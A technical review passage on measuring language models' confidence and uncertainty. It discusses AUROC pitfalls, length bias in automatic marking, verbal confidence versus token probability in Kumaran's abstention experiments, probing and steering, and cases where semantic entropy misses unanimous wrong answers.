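In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) examined whether a model's confidence contains anything specific to that model. They asked 20 models to judge, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. One benchmark was SQuAD, a reading test that they turned into a test of factual recall by removing the passages.

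Ordinary correlations work badly on such data. If one model answers yes to 90% of questions and another to 30%, all of them among the first model's 90%, both sets of answers fit a single ordering of the questions, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.22. Moran and Whiting instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes or no as the result of cutting a normally distributed quantity at a threshold and estimates the correlation between the underlying quantities. In this example it would be 1. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for many correlations.

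On SQuAD, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The pattern was weaker on a general knowledge test and a legal one. The mathematics and coding results violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

A second test compared pairs of models to see whether a model that said it could answer a question did better on it than one that said it could not. On SQuAD, Kendall's τ between the differences in confidence and the differences in performance averaged only 0.037, and the correlation vanished when both models had similar overall accuracy. It remained on the MATH benchmark, but there it came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The reasoning models often solved the problem before stating whether they could.

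Moran and Whiting also used the average judgement of all the models to predict whether an individual model's answer was correct. For GPT-4o on SQuAD, this consensus had an AUROC of 0.751, against 0.731 for GPT-4o's own judgement averaged over 20 attempts. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.750 and 0.622. The consensus had the higher AUROC in six of seven cases and was practically tied in the other. These comparisons don't show whether a model's own judgement adds anything to the consensus. Testing that would require a nested regression with both.

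Other evidence suggests that much of what predicts errors is shared across models. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's confidence from its record on similar past tasks. They found that another model's record usually works almost as well for calibration, but fails where the models make different errors.

### Reconciling the two results

In the delegation game, some models' decisions follow the uncertainty in their own answers, even after controlling for the cues Ackerman listed. The game can't show that this uncertainty is specific to the model, because none of the controls measures how other models did on the questions, and a question can be hard in ways that its topic, length and rated difficulty don't capture. If another model's entropy predicted GPT-4o's decisions as well as GPT-4o's own entropy did, the correlation would reflect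 shared difficulty. Adding other models' success rates to the controls would test this.

The 20-model study compares models and gives good evidence that their yes-or-no judgements contain almost no information about their relative strengths on factual questions. But it can't show that models lack access to their own uncertainty. If every model read its own uncertainty accurately, and all of them were uncertain about the same questions, the analysis would still find one shared factor. A single factor also accounted for about 68% of the variance in performance on SQuAD, which limited how much the judgements could reflect individual strengths.

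The yes-or-no format may also lose information. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier predicted correctness better than the model's own yes-or-no judgement. The classifier used only features such as length and hedging words in the question and in the reasoning the model wrote before that judgement.

The two results are therefore compatible. A model may act on real internal uncertainty that mostly reflects what is hard for all models.

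### Length in the signals and in the marking

Answer length is another common cause, and it can distort the correctness labels as well as the signals. Longer answers get a lower sequence probability, and some automatic marking penalises them too. ROUGE-L F1, a widely used marking score, measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "2000", the answer "2000" scores 1, but "The Øresund Bridge opened in 2000" scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches. That is below the common threshold of 0.5, so the program marks a correct answer wrong.

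Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when such errors distort comparisons between signals. Let *p* be the share of answers marked right that are right, and *q* the share marked wrong that are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the signal once we know whether an answer is truly right, their formula simplifies to

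$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (p+q-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Both signals score lower than they should, but their ranking is still correct.

The order of the signals can change if marking errors are related to a signal. Suppose there are 50 short and 50 long answers, with 30 right in each group. Length is unrelated to correctness, so a signal that only ranks short answers as more likely to be right has an AUROC of 0.50. If the marking program marks half of the right long answers as wrong, that AUROC rises to 0.65.

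Santilli and colleagues found this effect when they evaluated eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of marking answers, across four models and four datasets. Length alone did about as well as real uncertainty methods when the marking used word overlap or numerical representations of meaning, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. The ranking of sequence probability, perplexity and probes also changed greatly. On 450 answers, each marked by four people, the language-model judges agreed best with the human marks.

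It's therefore better to correct length bias in the marking before applying any statistical control for length. A probe or trained head fitted to biased labels can learn the bias, and its score will then depend on length for reasons unrelated to correctness. If the same language model both marks the answers and produces the uncertainty score, its marking errors may also correlate with that score.

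Even with accurate labels, length may still affect the signals. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE (2025)* fits the trend between an uncertainty score and output length, then corrects the score for that trend. It treats tasks where quality doesn't depend on length, such as translation, separately from tasks where it does, such as summarisation and reasoning, and uses quality labels to estimate the genuine trend in the second group. Without that step, the correction could remove useful information, such as the link between longer solutions and harder problems in Bao and colleagues' data.

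### Comparing answers to the same question

Sampling several answers to each question lets us control for difficulty without measuring it. We compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty is the same for both.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer |
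|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard question | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The ten right and ten wrong answers form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right answer comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question, so the right answer scores higher. In one pair, the reverse is true. The remaining 18 pairs compare answers to the same question, and all are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each question, however, the AUROC is 0.50, so the signal can't help choose between answers to the same question, even though it separates the two questions very well.

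In real data, the share of right-wrong pairs that compare different questions can be even higher. It averaged 99% when Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics questions and one set of science questions. A pooled AUROC therefore hardly measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Their best token-level score, the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, had a pooled AUROC of 0.80 but only 0.62 within questions. The average log-probability of the most likely token had an AUROC of 0.53 within questions.

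Calibration can be just as misleading. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 answers per question from nine models and weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it. A stated confidence of 0 or 1 had the best calibration after rescaling, with an error of 0.005, but it ranked a right answer above a wrong one to the same question in only 52% of pairs. P(True) had a calibration error of 0.030 but ranked 62% of pairs correctly. Weighting ten votes by P(True) matched the accuracy of about 19 unweighted votes, while weighting them by the stated 0-or-1 confidence matched only about 11.

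Anyone running this comparison has to make two choices that affect the result:

- **Ties.** These should count half. Under a formula that counts only strict wins, such as the one Taubenfeld and colleagues print, a signal that never varies scores 0 instead of 0.5.
- **Weights.** Zhou and colleagues give every question equal weight, while Taubenfeld and colleagues give every pair equal weight. With 30 samples, a question with 15 right answers supplies 225 pairs, but a question with one supplies only 29.

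Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong drop out, because they have no pair of right and wrong answers to compare. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this left 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question. When they used their token score to rank questions by how often the model got them right, it put 74% of question pairs in the correct order. On the remaining questions, that fell to 67%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from the within-question figure. Some of the score's apparent advantage across questions therefore came from questions the model always got right or always got wrong.

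Signals that score whole questions, such as semantic entropy, always have a within-question AUROC of 0.50. Within-question comparisons suit signals that score individual answers, including the probes that some later studies test this way. These comparisons control for question difficulty but not answer length, because a model can give both short and long answers to the same question.

### When a control removes what we want to measure

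A model's own success rate, which repeated sampling already provides, reflects the model's individual strengths and weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the question. Using it to control for difficulty would therefore also control for the strengths and weaknesses that self-knowledge would be about.

Suppose other models get each of two questions right half the time. The model under study gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and its stated confidence is 90% and 10%. Its confidence shows excellent self-knowledge that no one could get from the other models' results. This self-knowledge remains after controlling for the other models' success rate, but controlling for the model's own success rate removes all of it, which would wrongly suggest that the stated confidence contains nothing beyond difficulty.

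Some controls may remove a model's self-knowledge in less obvious ways. One of Ackerman's controls was the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. If the model bases that estimate partly on how easily it produces an answer, controlling for the estimate also removes some self-knowledge, and the partial correlation understates the true link between decisions and uncertainty. Controlling for other models' success rates can also remove too much if those models are closely related and have the same gaps in their training.

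Selecting questions can have a similar effect. Moran and Whiting found that the main confidence factor and the main performance factor correlated at 0.59 on SQuAD, but only at 0.23 after they removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. The lower correlation shows how little the shared confidence factor helps on contested questions. But removing the easiest and hardest questions also narrows the range of both factors, which would lower the correlation even if the underlying relationship stayed the same.

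### Choosing controls by use

A useful rule is to control for whatever the decision holds fixed, and to leave in whatever varies.

| Decision | What is fixed | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers a person should check, across many questions | Neither question nor model answer | No control for difficulty; compare the signal with cheap rivals such as length |
| Which of several answers to one question to return | The question | Within-question comparison |
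| Which model should answer a question | The question, while the model varies | Control for other models' success, or compare models in pairs |

In the first case, a signal that only tracks question difficulty is still useful, because most errors occur on hard questions, but controlling for difficulty would make it look useless. In the second case, the signal has no value.

Zhou and colleagues used token scores from the first 1,000 tokens, which rank questions well, to decide how many answers to sample for each question. They weighted the votes with scores from the last 500 tokens, where the within-question information is stronger. The method reached 79.5% accuracy and generated 17.6% as many tokens as a plain majority vote over 256 answers, which reached 78.7%.

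The controls for a claim about self-knowledge should cover the other plausible explanations of the result. To argue that a model does more than react to a question's wording, we control for features of the question and for outside difficulty ratings. To argue that it has knowledge specific to itself, we also need other models' results. Reporting each control separately helps readers see which explanation to take seriously if a signal's contribution disappears under only one of them. *Beyond Confidence (2026)* does this for 12 models. It tests whether self-assessments predict correctness after controlling for length, then after controlling for external difficulty ratings, and gives the change in McFadden's R² for each.

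## Verbal confidence and token probability: what is left of each

Kumaran's study combines most of the methods described so far, including nested regressions, residuals of each signal after regressing it on the other, and a control for difficulty. The two outcomes are whether an answer is correct and whether the model later withholds it.

### How the experiment works

In the first phase, a model answers a question. In a separate prompt, Kumaran then shows it the question and its answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The model picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which Kumaran scores from 0.05 to 0.95. In another version, the model gives a whole number from 0 to 100. Nothing in this phase mentions the later decision.

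In the second phase, a new prompt shows the question and answer again, but not the confidence rating. The model either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces it with "I don't know".

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran used in a four-option version, and science and mathematics questions from the ten-option MMLU-Pro. Each of the eight combinations of model and dataset had 500 to 2,000 questions. Token probability is the probability of the chosen option, rescaled using separate questions to bring it closer to the model's accuracy.

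The models withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers. In all eight combinations they withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points.

### Predicting the decision and predicting the truth

Kumaran compares the two outcomes by subtracting one AUROC from the other:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{withholding}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

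For withholding, the AUROC measures how often a withheld answer has lower confidence than a kept one. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the class ratings had an AUROC of 0.80 for withholding but only 0.53 for correctness, a gap of 0.26 before rounding. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.62 for withholding and 0.66 for correctness, a gap of −0.04.

The other combinations mostly followed this pattern. The median gap was 0.13 for class ratings, 0.20 for numeric ratings (excluding one combination in which nearly every rating was 100) and 0.02 for token probability. But on SimpleQA, token probability had gaps of 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

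A gap like this can arise even if verbal confidence estimates only correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 0.8, the rating would predict the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran recognises this problem and relies on the residuals to solve it.

### The decomposition

Nested logistic regressions with both verbal measures and token probability split the explained variance as follows. Each figure is a percentage of the McFadden's R² that the three signals reach together:

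| Part | Correctness | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Only token probability | 42–87% | 0.5–24% (median 11%) |
| Only one verbal measure | Median 2% | 16–64% for the stronger measure (median 34%) |
| Shared | 10–44% (median 19%) | 35–56% (median 45%) |

Token probability accounts for most of what the signals explain about correctness, and each verbal measure adds very little to it. For withholding, the stronger verbal measure usually adds more than token probability. The exception is GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where token probability adds 21% and the numeric rating adds 16%.

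These are shares of totals that are often small. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the 87% is 87% of an R² of 0.063. The totals also can't be compared between the two outcomes, because McFadden's R² depends on how common each outcome is.

The shared row pools every overlap among the three signals, including variance that only the two verbal measures share. Kumaran interprets the 45% as structure common to verbal confidence and token probability, but some of it may not be shared with token probability. Because of this pooling, the figures for each verbal measure also understate what the two jointly add. Entering the two verbal measures as one block would solve both problems.

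### Residuals in both directions

Kumaran next removed from each signal the part that the other predicts linearly. These are the AUROCs of the class ratings before and after removing token probability:

| Model and dataset | Correctness: before | After | Withholding: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
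| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

For withholding, the eight values above have a median of 0.64, although Kumaran's supplement gives 0.67. For correctness, the median is 0.49. How much survives varies a lot. Gemma 4's ratings on SimpleQA keep about nine tenths of their above-chance AUROC for withholding, while GPT-4o's keep about a sixth.

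After verbal confidence is removed from token probability, the residual still predicts both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and withholding (median AUROC 0.63). The residuals of the two signals predict withholding about equally well, and Kumaran found no reliable difference between them (p = 0.23). They differ clearly only in predicting correctness.

### Further controls

Token probability might miss some of what makes an answer right, so Kumaran also removed the correctness label itself from the class ratings. The ratings kept at least 75% of their above-chance AUROC for withholding when only the label was removed, and 17% to 92% when token probability was removed too. On SimpleQA, Kumaran then added a difficulty score to the variables removed, the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, and the percentages changed by less than two points. This suggests that question difficulty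 doesn't explain the link between the ratings and withholding, although one model's success rate is an incomplete measure of difficulty.

The standard decision prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Without that warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%. The median gap was still 0.16 for class ratings and 0.01 for token probability.

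The result also holds when the model isn't shown its earlier answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), models answered each question again with abstention as a fifth option. Verbal confidence and token probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, adding either signal to a regression that already included the other improved the prediction of abstention.

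### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-OSS-120B. They answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and two harder sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Class ratings predicted withholding better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of 0.16.

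The contribution of verbal confidence is harder to isolate in these models because token probability is a weak basis for comparison once the reasoning has settled the answer. To get an earlier reading, Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer and recorded the option probabilities. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the likeliest option already had an average probability above 0.99. On SuperGPQA, the models often hadn't settled on an answer yet, and the reading predicted correctness at close to chance (0.52). A reading taken after the reasoning had ended reached only 0.58. Two of the four models provided no option probabilities.

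In the seven combinations with both signals, the signals' roles in predicting correctness were largely reversed, and verbal confidence uniquely accounted for most of the explained variance in six of them. For withholding, verbal confidence uniquely accounted for a median of 96% of the explained variance. After Kumaran removed the correctness label and token probability from the verbal confidence ratings, the ratings kept a median of 87% of their above-chance AUROC for withholding.

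However, adjusting for a weak control removes little of the ratings' predictive power, and a right-or-wrong label doesn't record how strong the evidence for an answer was. The remaining predictive power could therefore still come largely from evidence about correctness. These results support the gap but don't show that the rest of verbal confidence is unrelated to truth. The reasoning text also appears in both the rating and decision prompts, so a phrase in it such as "this is a guess" could lead to both a low rating and an abstention.

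### Two accounts that predict the same thing

Kumaran uses the residuals to choose between two accounts of verbal confidence. In the noisy-estimate account, the rating *v* is evidence of correctness *z* plus random noise *e*. In the commitment account, it is the same evidence plus a component *c*, a readiness to stand behind the answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right:

$$v = z + e \qquad\text{or}\qquad v = z + c$$

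In both accounts, the model abstains when *v* falls below a threshold. Kumaran argues that if the noisy-estimate account were true, the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither outcome. Because the residual predicts withholding, Kumaran favours the commitment account.

But the threshold rule doesn't imply that prediction, because noise that affects the decision also helps to predict it. Kumaran argues in the same way that the commitment component predicts the decision because an answer with a low *c* is more likely to fall below the threshold. As written, the two accounts differ only in what they call the second term.

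The effect can be large. Suppose *z* and *e* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the model withholds half its answers. Removing *z* leaves *e*, which has an AUROC of 0.50 for correctness but 0.83 for withholding. If the noise *e* makes up only a tenth of the rating's variance, its AUROC for withholding is still 0.64, the same as Kumaran's median.

The experiment differs from both accounts because the decision prompt doesn't contain the rating. The model therefore can't use its rating to decide, and noise that arises only while it produces the rating can't affect the decision. If all the noise arose then, Kumaran's prediction would be right, and the results count against this version of the noisy-estimate account.

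Noise can also arise earlier, in an internal state that influences both the rating and the decision. The two prompts are identical up to the end of the model's answer, and the non-reasoning models process them from left to right without random sampling, so they should reach the same internal state at that point in both calls. Any error in that state can affect both outputs. For example, a model might treat a famous name as evidence that an option is correct. It would then rate such answers too highly and keep them too often, even if the rating and the decision both came from a single, mistaken estimate of correctness.

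So we can't tell from the residual for withholding whether the model is acting on a mistaken estimate of correctness or has a separate readiness to commit. Kumaran's broader position is compatible with either. The paper accepts that verbal confidence contains some information about correctness, and that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Its main claim, which has good evidence behind it, is that verbal confidence predicts what the model does with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

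### Residuals below chance

In four of the eight combinations, the residual of the class ratings has an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness, so higher residuals tend to go with wrong answers. Kumaran treats this reversal as strong evidence that the residual is not extra evidence of correctness, since such evidence should push the AUROC above 0.5. A reversal can also arise in two less interesting ways.

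Tied ratings can make the residual misleading. Of Gemma 4's 296 numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro, 292 were 100. Subtracting a small multiple of token probability from an almost constant number leaves a residual that ranks answers in the opposite order to token probability. Token probability had AUROCs of 0.79 for correctness and 0.82 for withholding. The residual had AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18, almost exactly 1 minus those values, so it looks strongly reversed even though the ratings contain almost no information.

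Class ratings have only ten possible values, so they also have many ties. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, their residual had an AUROC of 0.41. If the residual followed a bell curve, this would correspond to a unique McFadden's R² of about 0.02, but the regression gave only 0.002, so ties probably cause most of that reversal. But ties can't explain why the residual predicts withholding, because token probability predicts withholding too, and ties therefore push that AUROC down as well.

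The other possibility is suppression. Suppose token probability is *z* + *w*, where *w* is an unrelated influence such as familiar wording with the same variance as *z*. Suppose verbal confidence is 0.5*z* + *w*, so that it contains less evidence but just as much of the unrelated influence. The regression predicts verbal confidence as 0.75 times token probability, which leaves

$$0.5z + w - 0.75(z+w) = 0.25w - 0.25z$$

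The residual falls as the evidence rises, even though verbal confidence rises with the evidence. This negative relationship could cancel out the effect of any evidence that verbal confidence contains and token probability lacks. A residual that predicts correctness no better than chance therefore doesn't prove that verbal confidence has no evidence of its own, but it does show that the residual has little practical use as a predictor in these models.

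Kumaran replies that token probability needn't be a perfect measure of evidence, as long as it captures most of the correctness-related variance it shares with verbal confidence. Other work supports treating it as a measure of evidence in simple tasks. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of visual stimuli and varied how clearly each image favoured one answer. They measured confidence as the gap between the scores that determine the two answers' probabilities. This gap predicted correctness even among images of equal difficulty.

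It also passed a stricter test, in which the gap grew on right answers but shrank on wrong ones as images became clearer. We expect this from a noisy measure of evidence, because only unusually large noise can produce a wrong answer on a clear image, and it will usually push the evidence only just past the boundary. The full pattern didn't appear in complex visual reasoning, so token probability may be a better reference for recalling facts than for the harder problems in MMLU-Pro.

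### Evidence from inside the models

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's hidden states on SimpleQA, just after the answer and before any mention of abstaining. A linear probe on these states predicted the later decision whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The three confidence signals together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of this information isn't available from the question alone.

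The two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles (cosine −0.01), which suggests that the model represents the decision and correctness separately. Gemma 4 on SimpleQA is a weak test of this, though. It withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, the smallest difference among the eight combinations, so information about correctness would have done little to help a probe predict that decision. Gemma 3 is a better test because it had a larger difference, withholding 75% of its wrong answers and 62% of its right ones. Its probes were also nearly at right angles.

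Kumaran then tested whether this internal information affects behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a chosen vector to its hidden states while it runs. To make the vector, Kumaran subtracted the average hidden state for 100 answers with low ratings from the average for 100 with high ratings, then removed the component along the corresponding direction for token probability. Steering with this vector toward low confidence during the decision made Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 other questions. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

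In Gemma 3, the directions for the two signals were too similar to separate (a cosine of about 0.80), so the result comes from only one model. It is still good evidence that something specific to verbal confidence can influence the decision, which correlations alone couldn't show. Kumaran claims only that the rating and the decision reflect a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the decision.

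We can't tell from the steering result what that state represents, because a model would abstain more if steering lowered either a mistaken estimate of correctness or a separate readiness to commit to an answer. The vector that remains after removing the token-probability direction may also still contain evidence about correctness.

### What a user can infer from a stated confidence

For the four non-reasoning models, high stated confidence suggests that the model would keep its answer if given the chance to withdraw it. It is much less informative about whether the answer is right. Token probabilities, when available, predict correctness better, and adding stated confidence improves the prediction only slightly. For reasoning models, stated confidence may be the better predictor, with AUROCs for correctness from about 0.54 to 0.78, depending on the model and dataset.

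The link between confidence and withholding answers may not extend to other behaviour. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models often placed bets that contradicted their stated confidence, failed to use a search tool when confidence was low, and abandoned answers they had reported high confidence in.

The link also doesn't mean that models consider how bad a wrong answer would be. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed the models' stated confidence or how often they abstained. This is compatible with Kumaran's results, because confidence can predict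 *which* answers a model withholds even if the penalty doesn't affect how many it withholds.

Wang and colleagues also applied the best policy to the stated confidences automatically. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models, but every score was still below zero, so refusing every question would have done better. When the stakes are high, stated confidence on questions this hard isn't reliable enough to act on directly.

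### Designs that could separate the explanations

Kumaran's results leave three main explanations for why verbal confidence still predicts withholding after controlling for token probability. The remaining part of verbal confidence may reflect evidence of correctness that token probability misses, a mistaken estimate of correctness, or a separate readiness to commit to an answer. We can test the first explanation by also controlling for other measures of that evidence, such as the model's success rate over repeated attempts. If verbal confidence then no longer predicts withholding, the remaining part probably did contain evidence of correctness.

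Distinguishing a mistaken estimate from a readiness to commit requires changing one while holding the other fixed:

| Change | If the rating is a mistaken estimate | If it includes a readiness to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a rating of the same answer, but attribute it to another model | The rating still predicts whether the model withholds its own answer | The rating predicts this less well |
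| State a higher cost of errors before asking for the rating | The rating stays the same | The rating falls |

The test that changes the penalty is informative only if the change also affects decisions. Wang and colleagues' penalties barely affected them, so their finding that ratings stayed the same doesn't favour either explanation. An explicit threshold works better. In their earlier abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given percentage, and it abstained more as they raised that percentage. It also abstained more than the instruction required. When its token-probability confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Asking for a rating after giving the threshold would test whether the rating changes with the decision, although the model might just adjust its number to fit the instruction.

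*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) varied the user's follow-up message to see which signals changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, verbal confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy stayed flat or rose, while token probability often rose. P(True) barely changed unless the user suggested a wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 on average when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Signals that respond to different changes could still all estimate one underlying confidence, each with its own distortions, although Tran argues that they can't. For example, repeating an answer makes its tokens easier to predict, which can raise token probability without any new evidence that the answer is right. To rule out this distortion, a follow-up message would need to change the evidence for an answer without changing how familiar its wording is.

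## Sampling consistency: what it adds and which errors it cannot see

An answer's token probability covers only that exact wording. If it is 0.30, the other 0.70 might belong to different wordings of the same answer or to different answers, and only the second case suggests uncertainty about the answer itself. Sampling more answers to the same question shows which it is. For models that reason first, repeated runs also show whether different lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion, which you can't tell from the final answer's probability.

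Much of the benefit comes from grouping the samples by meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared semantic entropy with an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. Across 30 combinations of task and model, the average AUROC was 0.79 with grouping and 0.69 without it.

### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

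Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples fall into one group, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is a third divided by a half?" The model mostly read "a third" as 3 and answered 6 instead of two thirds. All ten samples fell into one group, so the entropy was zero.

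Unanimous wrong answers are common. *Semantic Energy* examined only the questions whose samples formed a single group. For Qwen3-8B, about 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese factual questions and about 25% were wrong on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on such questions because it gives every answer the same score. A score based on logits, the raw token scores that a model converts into probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and both datasets.

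*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors sampling consistency misses in this way, using GPT and Llama models on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. The share of hallucinated (false or unsupported) answers whose samples formed a single group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. Raising the sampling temperature made single groups less common but didn't consistently improve error detection.

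Within the single-group cases, they compared the token uncertainty of hallucinated answers with that of other answers. Their score is the sum of the average entropy over the most likely tokens at each position and a measure of how much the mean log-probability varies across samples. The median score was higher for hallucinated answers on six of the seven datasets, all except SQuAD.

But 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers in this group, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the median non-hallucinated answer. With a useless score, the share would be about 50%. The 56% must come from SQuAD, because the share can exceed half only where hallucinated answers have the lower median. A cut-off at the non-hallucinated median would also flag half of the non-hallucinated answers, and a higher cut-off that flagged fewer of them would miss more errors. Token uncertainty therefore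 detects some of the errors that semantic entropy misses, but many go undetected by both.

### Other reasons for a single group

Sampled answers can fall into a single group without being the same. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and two answers that differ only in a date or a digit can have nearly identical embeddings. With GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, while a version that uses the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.75, so the samples evidently differed in ways that the grouping hid. With GPT-4.1-mini, the second version did no better than chance (0.47), so the grouping doesn't explain every failure.

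Grouping can also be too fine. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, for which the sampled answers were either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The method counted these as two meanings, so it wrongly reported uncertainty.

Sometimes the answer being scored isn't among the samples. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, the question is which substance chemists were trying to synthesise when they discovered the dye mauveine. The model's low-temperature answer was quinoline, which is wrong, but all ten samples gave the correct answer, quinine. The entropy was therefore zero, but so was the share of samples agreeing with the scored answer, so that version of sampling consistency would have caught the error.

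Ji and colleagues also found correct answers among their low-entropy "hallucinations". For a question about the meaning of "fission", the reference answers were entries such as "Split (album)", so the marking program rejected a good definition. It's worth reading some of the unanimous answers marked wrong before concluding that a model is confidently wrong.

### Splitting the data where one signal is silent

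A modest correlation between two signals can hide the fact that one of them helps mainly where the other is silent. Here are invented results for 200 answers, with each signal reduced to two levels:

| Samples | Token probability | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | High | 100 | 90 |
| All agree | Low | 50 | 25 |
| Disagree | High | 20 | 6 |
| Disagree | Low | 30 | 9 |

Token probability and agreement among samples correlate at 0.24. When all the samples agree, 90% of answers with high token probability are right, compared with 50% of those with low token probability, so token probability has an AUROC of 0.75. When the samples disagree, 30% of answers are right whether token probability is high or low, so its AUROC is 0.50.

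The correlation can't reveal this pattern because it depends only on the "Answers" column. It would still be 0.24 if token probability helped only when the samples disagreed. A linear regression of correctness on both signals can't reveal it either, because it gives high token probability a single weight of 0.29, which averages a difference of 0.40 in one group with a difference of zero in the other.

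To find such a pattern, we can split the answers by whether the samples agree and compute the other signal's AUROC in each part. The split should depend only on that agreement and not on whether the answer is right, because a user won't know in advance if it is. Alternatively, we can add the product of the two signals to the regression, which lets the weight of one depend on the value of the other.

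In the table, half of all errors occur when the samples agree, but only 23% of unanimous answers are wrong. These two percentages are easy to confuse. Pawar and colleagues report the first kind of figure, and *Semantic Energy* reports the second, which is the one someone needs to judge a unanimous answer.

If token probability predicts errors among unanimous answers, it may just be measuring the same distribution more precisely than sampling does, rather than adding a different kind of information. An answer with a probability of 0.95 will come up in all ten samples about 60% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.999 about 99% of the time, so ten samples often don't distinguish them. To check, we could draw another 50 samples for each unanimous question. The answer with a probability of 0.95 would then stay unanimous only about 8% of the time. If token probability no longer improves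 error prediction once we include the new samples, its advantage was precision.

### Hedging and semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues compared semantic entropy with hedging in the answer's wording, which they call verbal uncertainty. They had a second model rate how decisive each answer sounded, instead of asking for a percentage. The correlation between hedging and semantic entropy ranged from 0.05 to 0.71 across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

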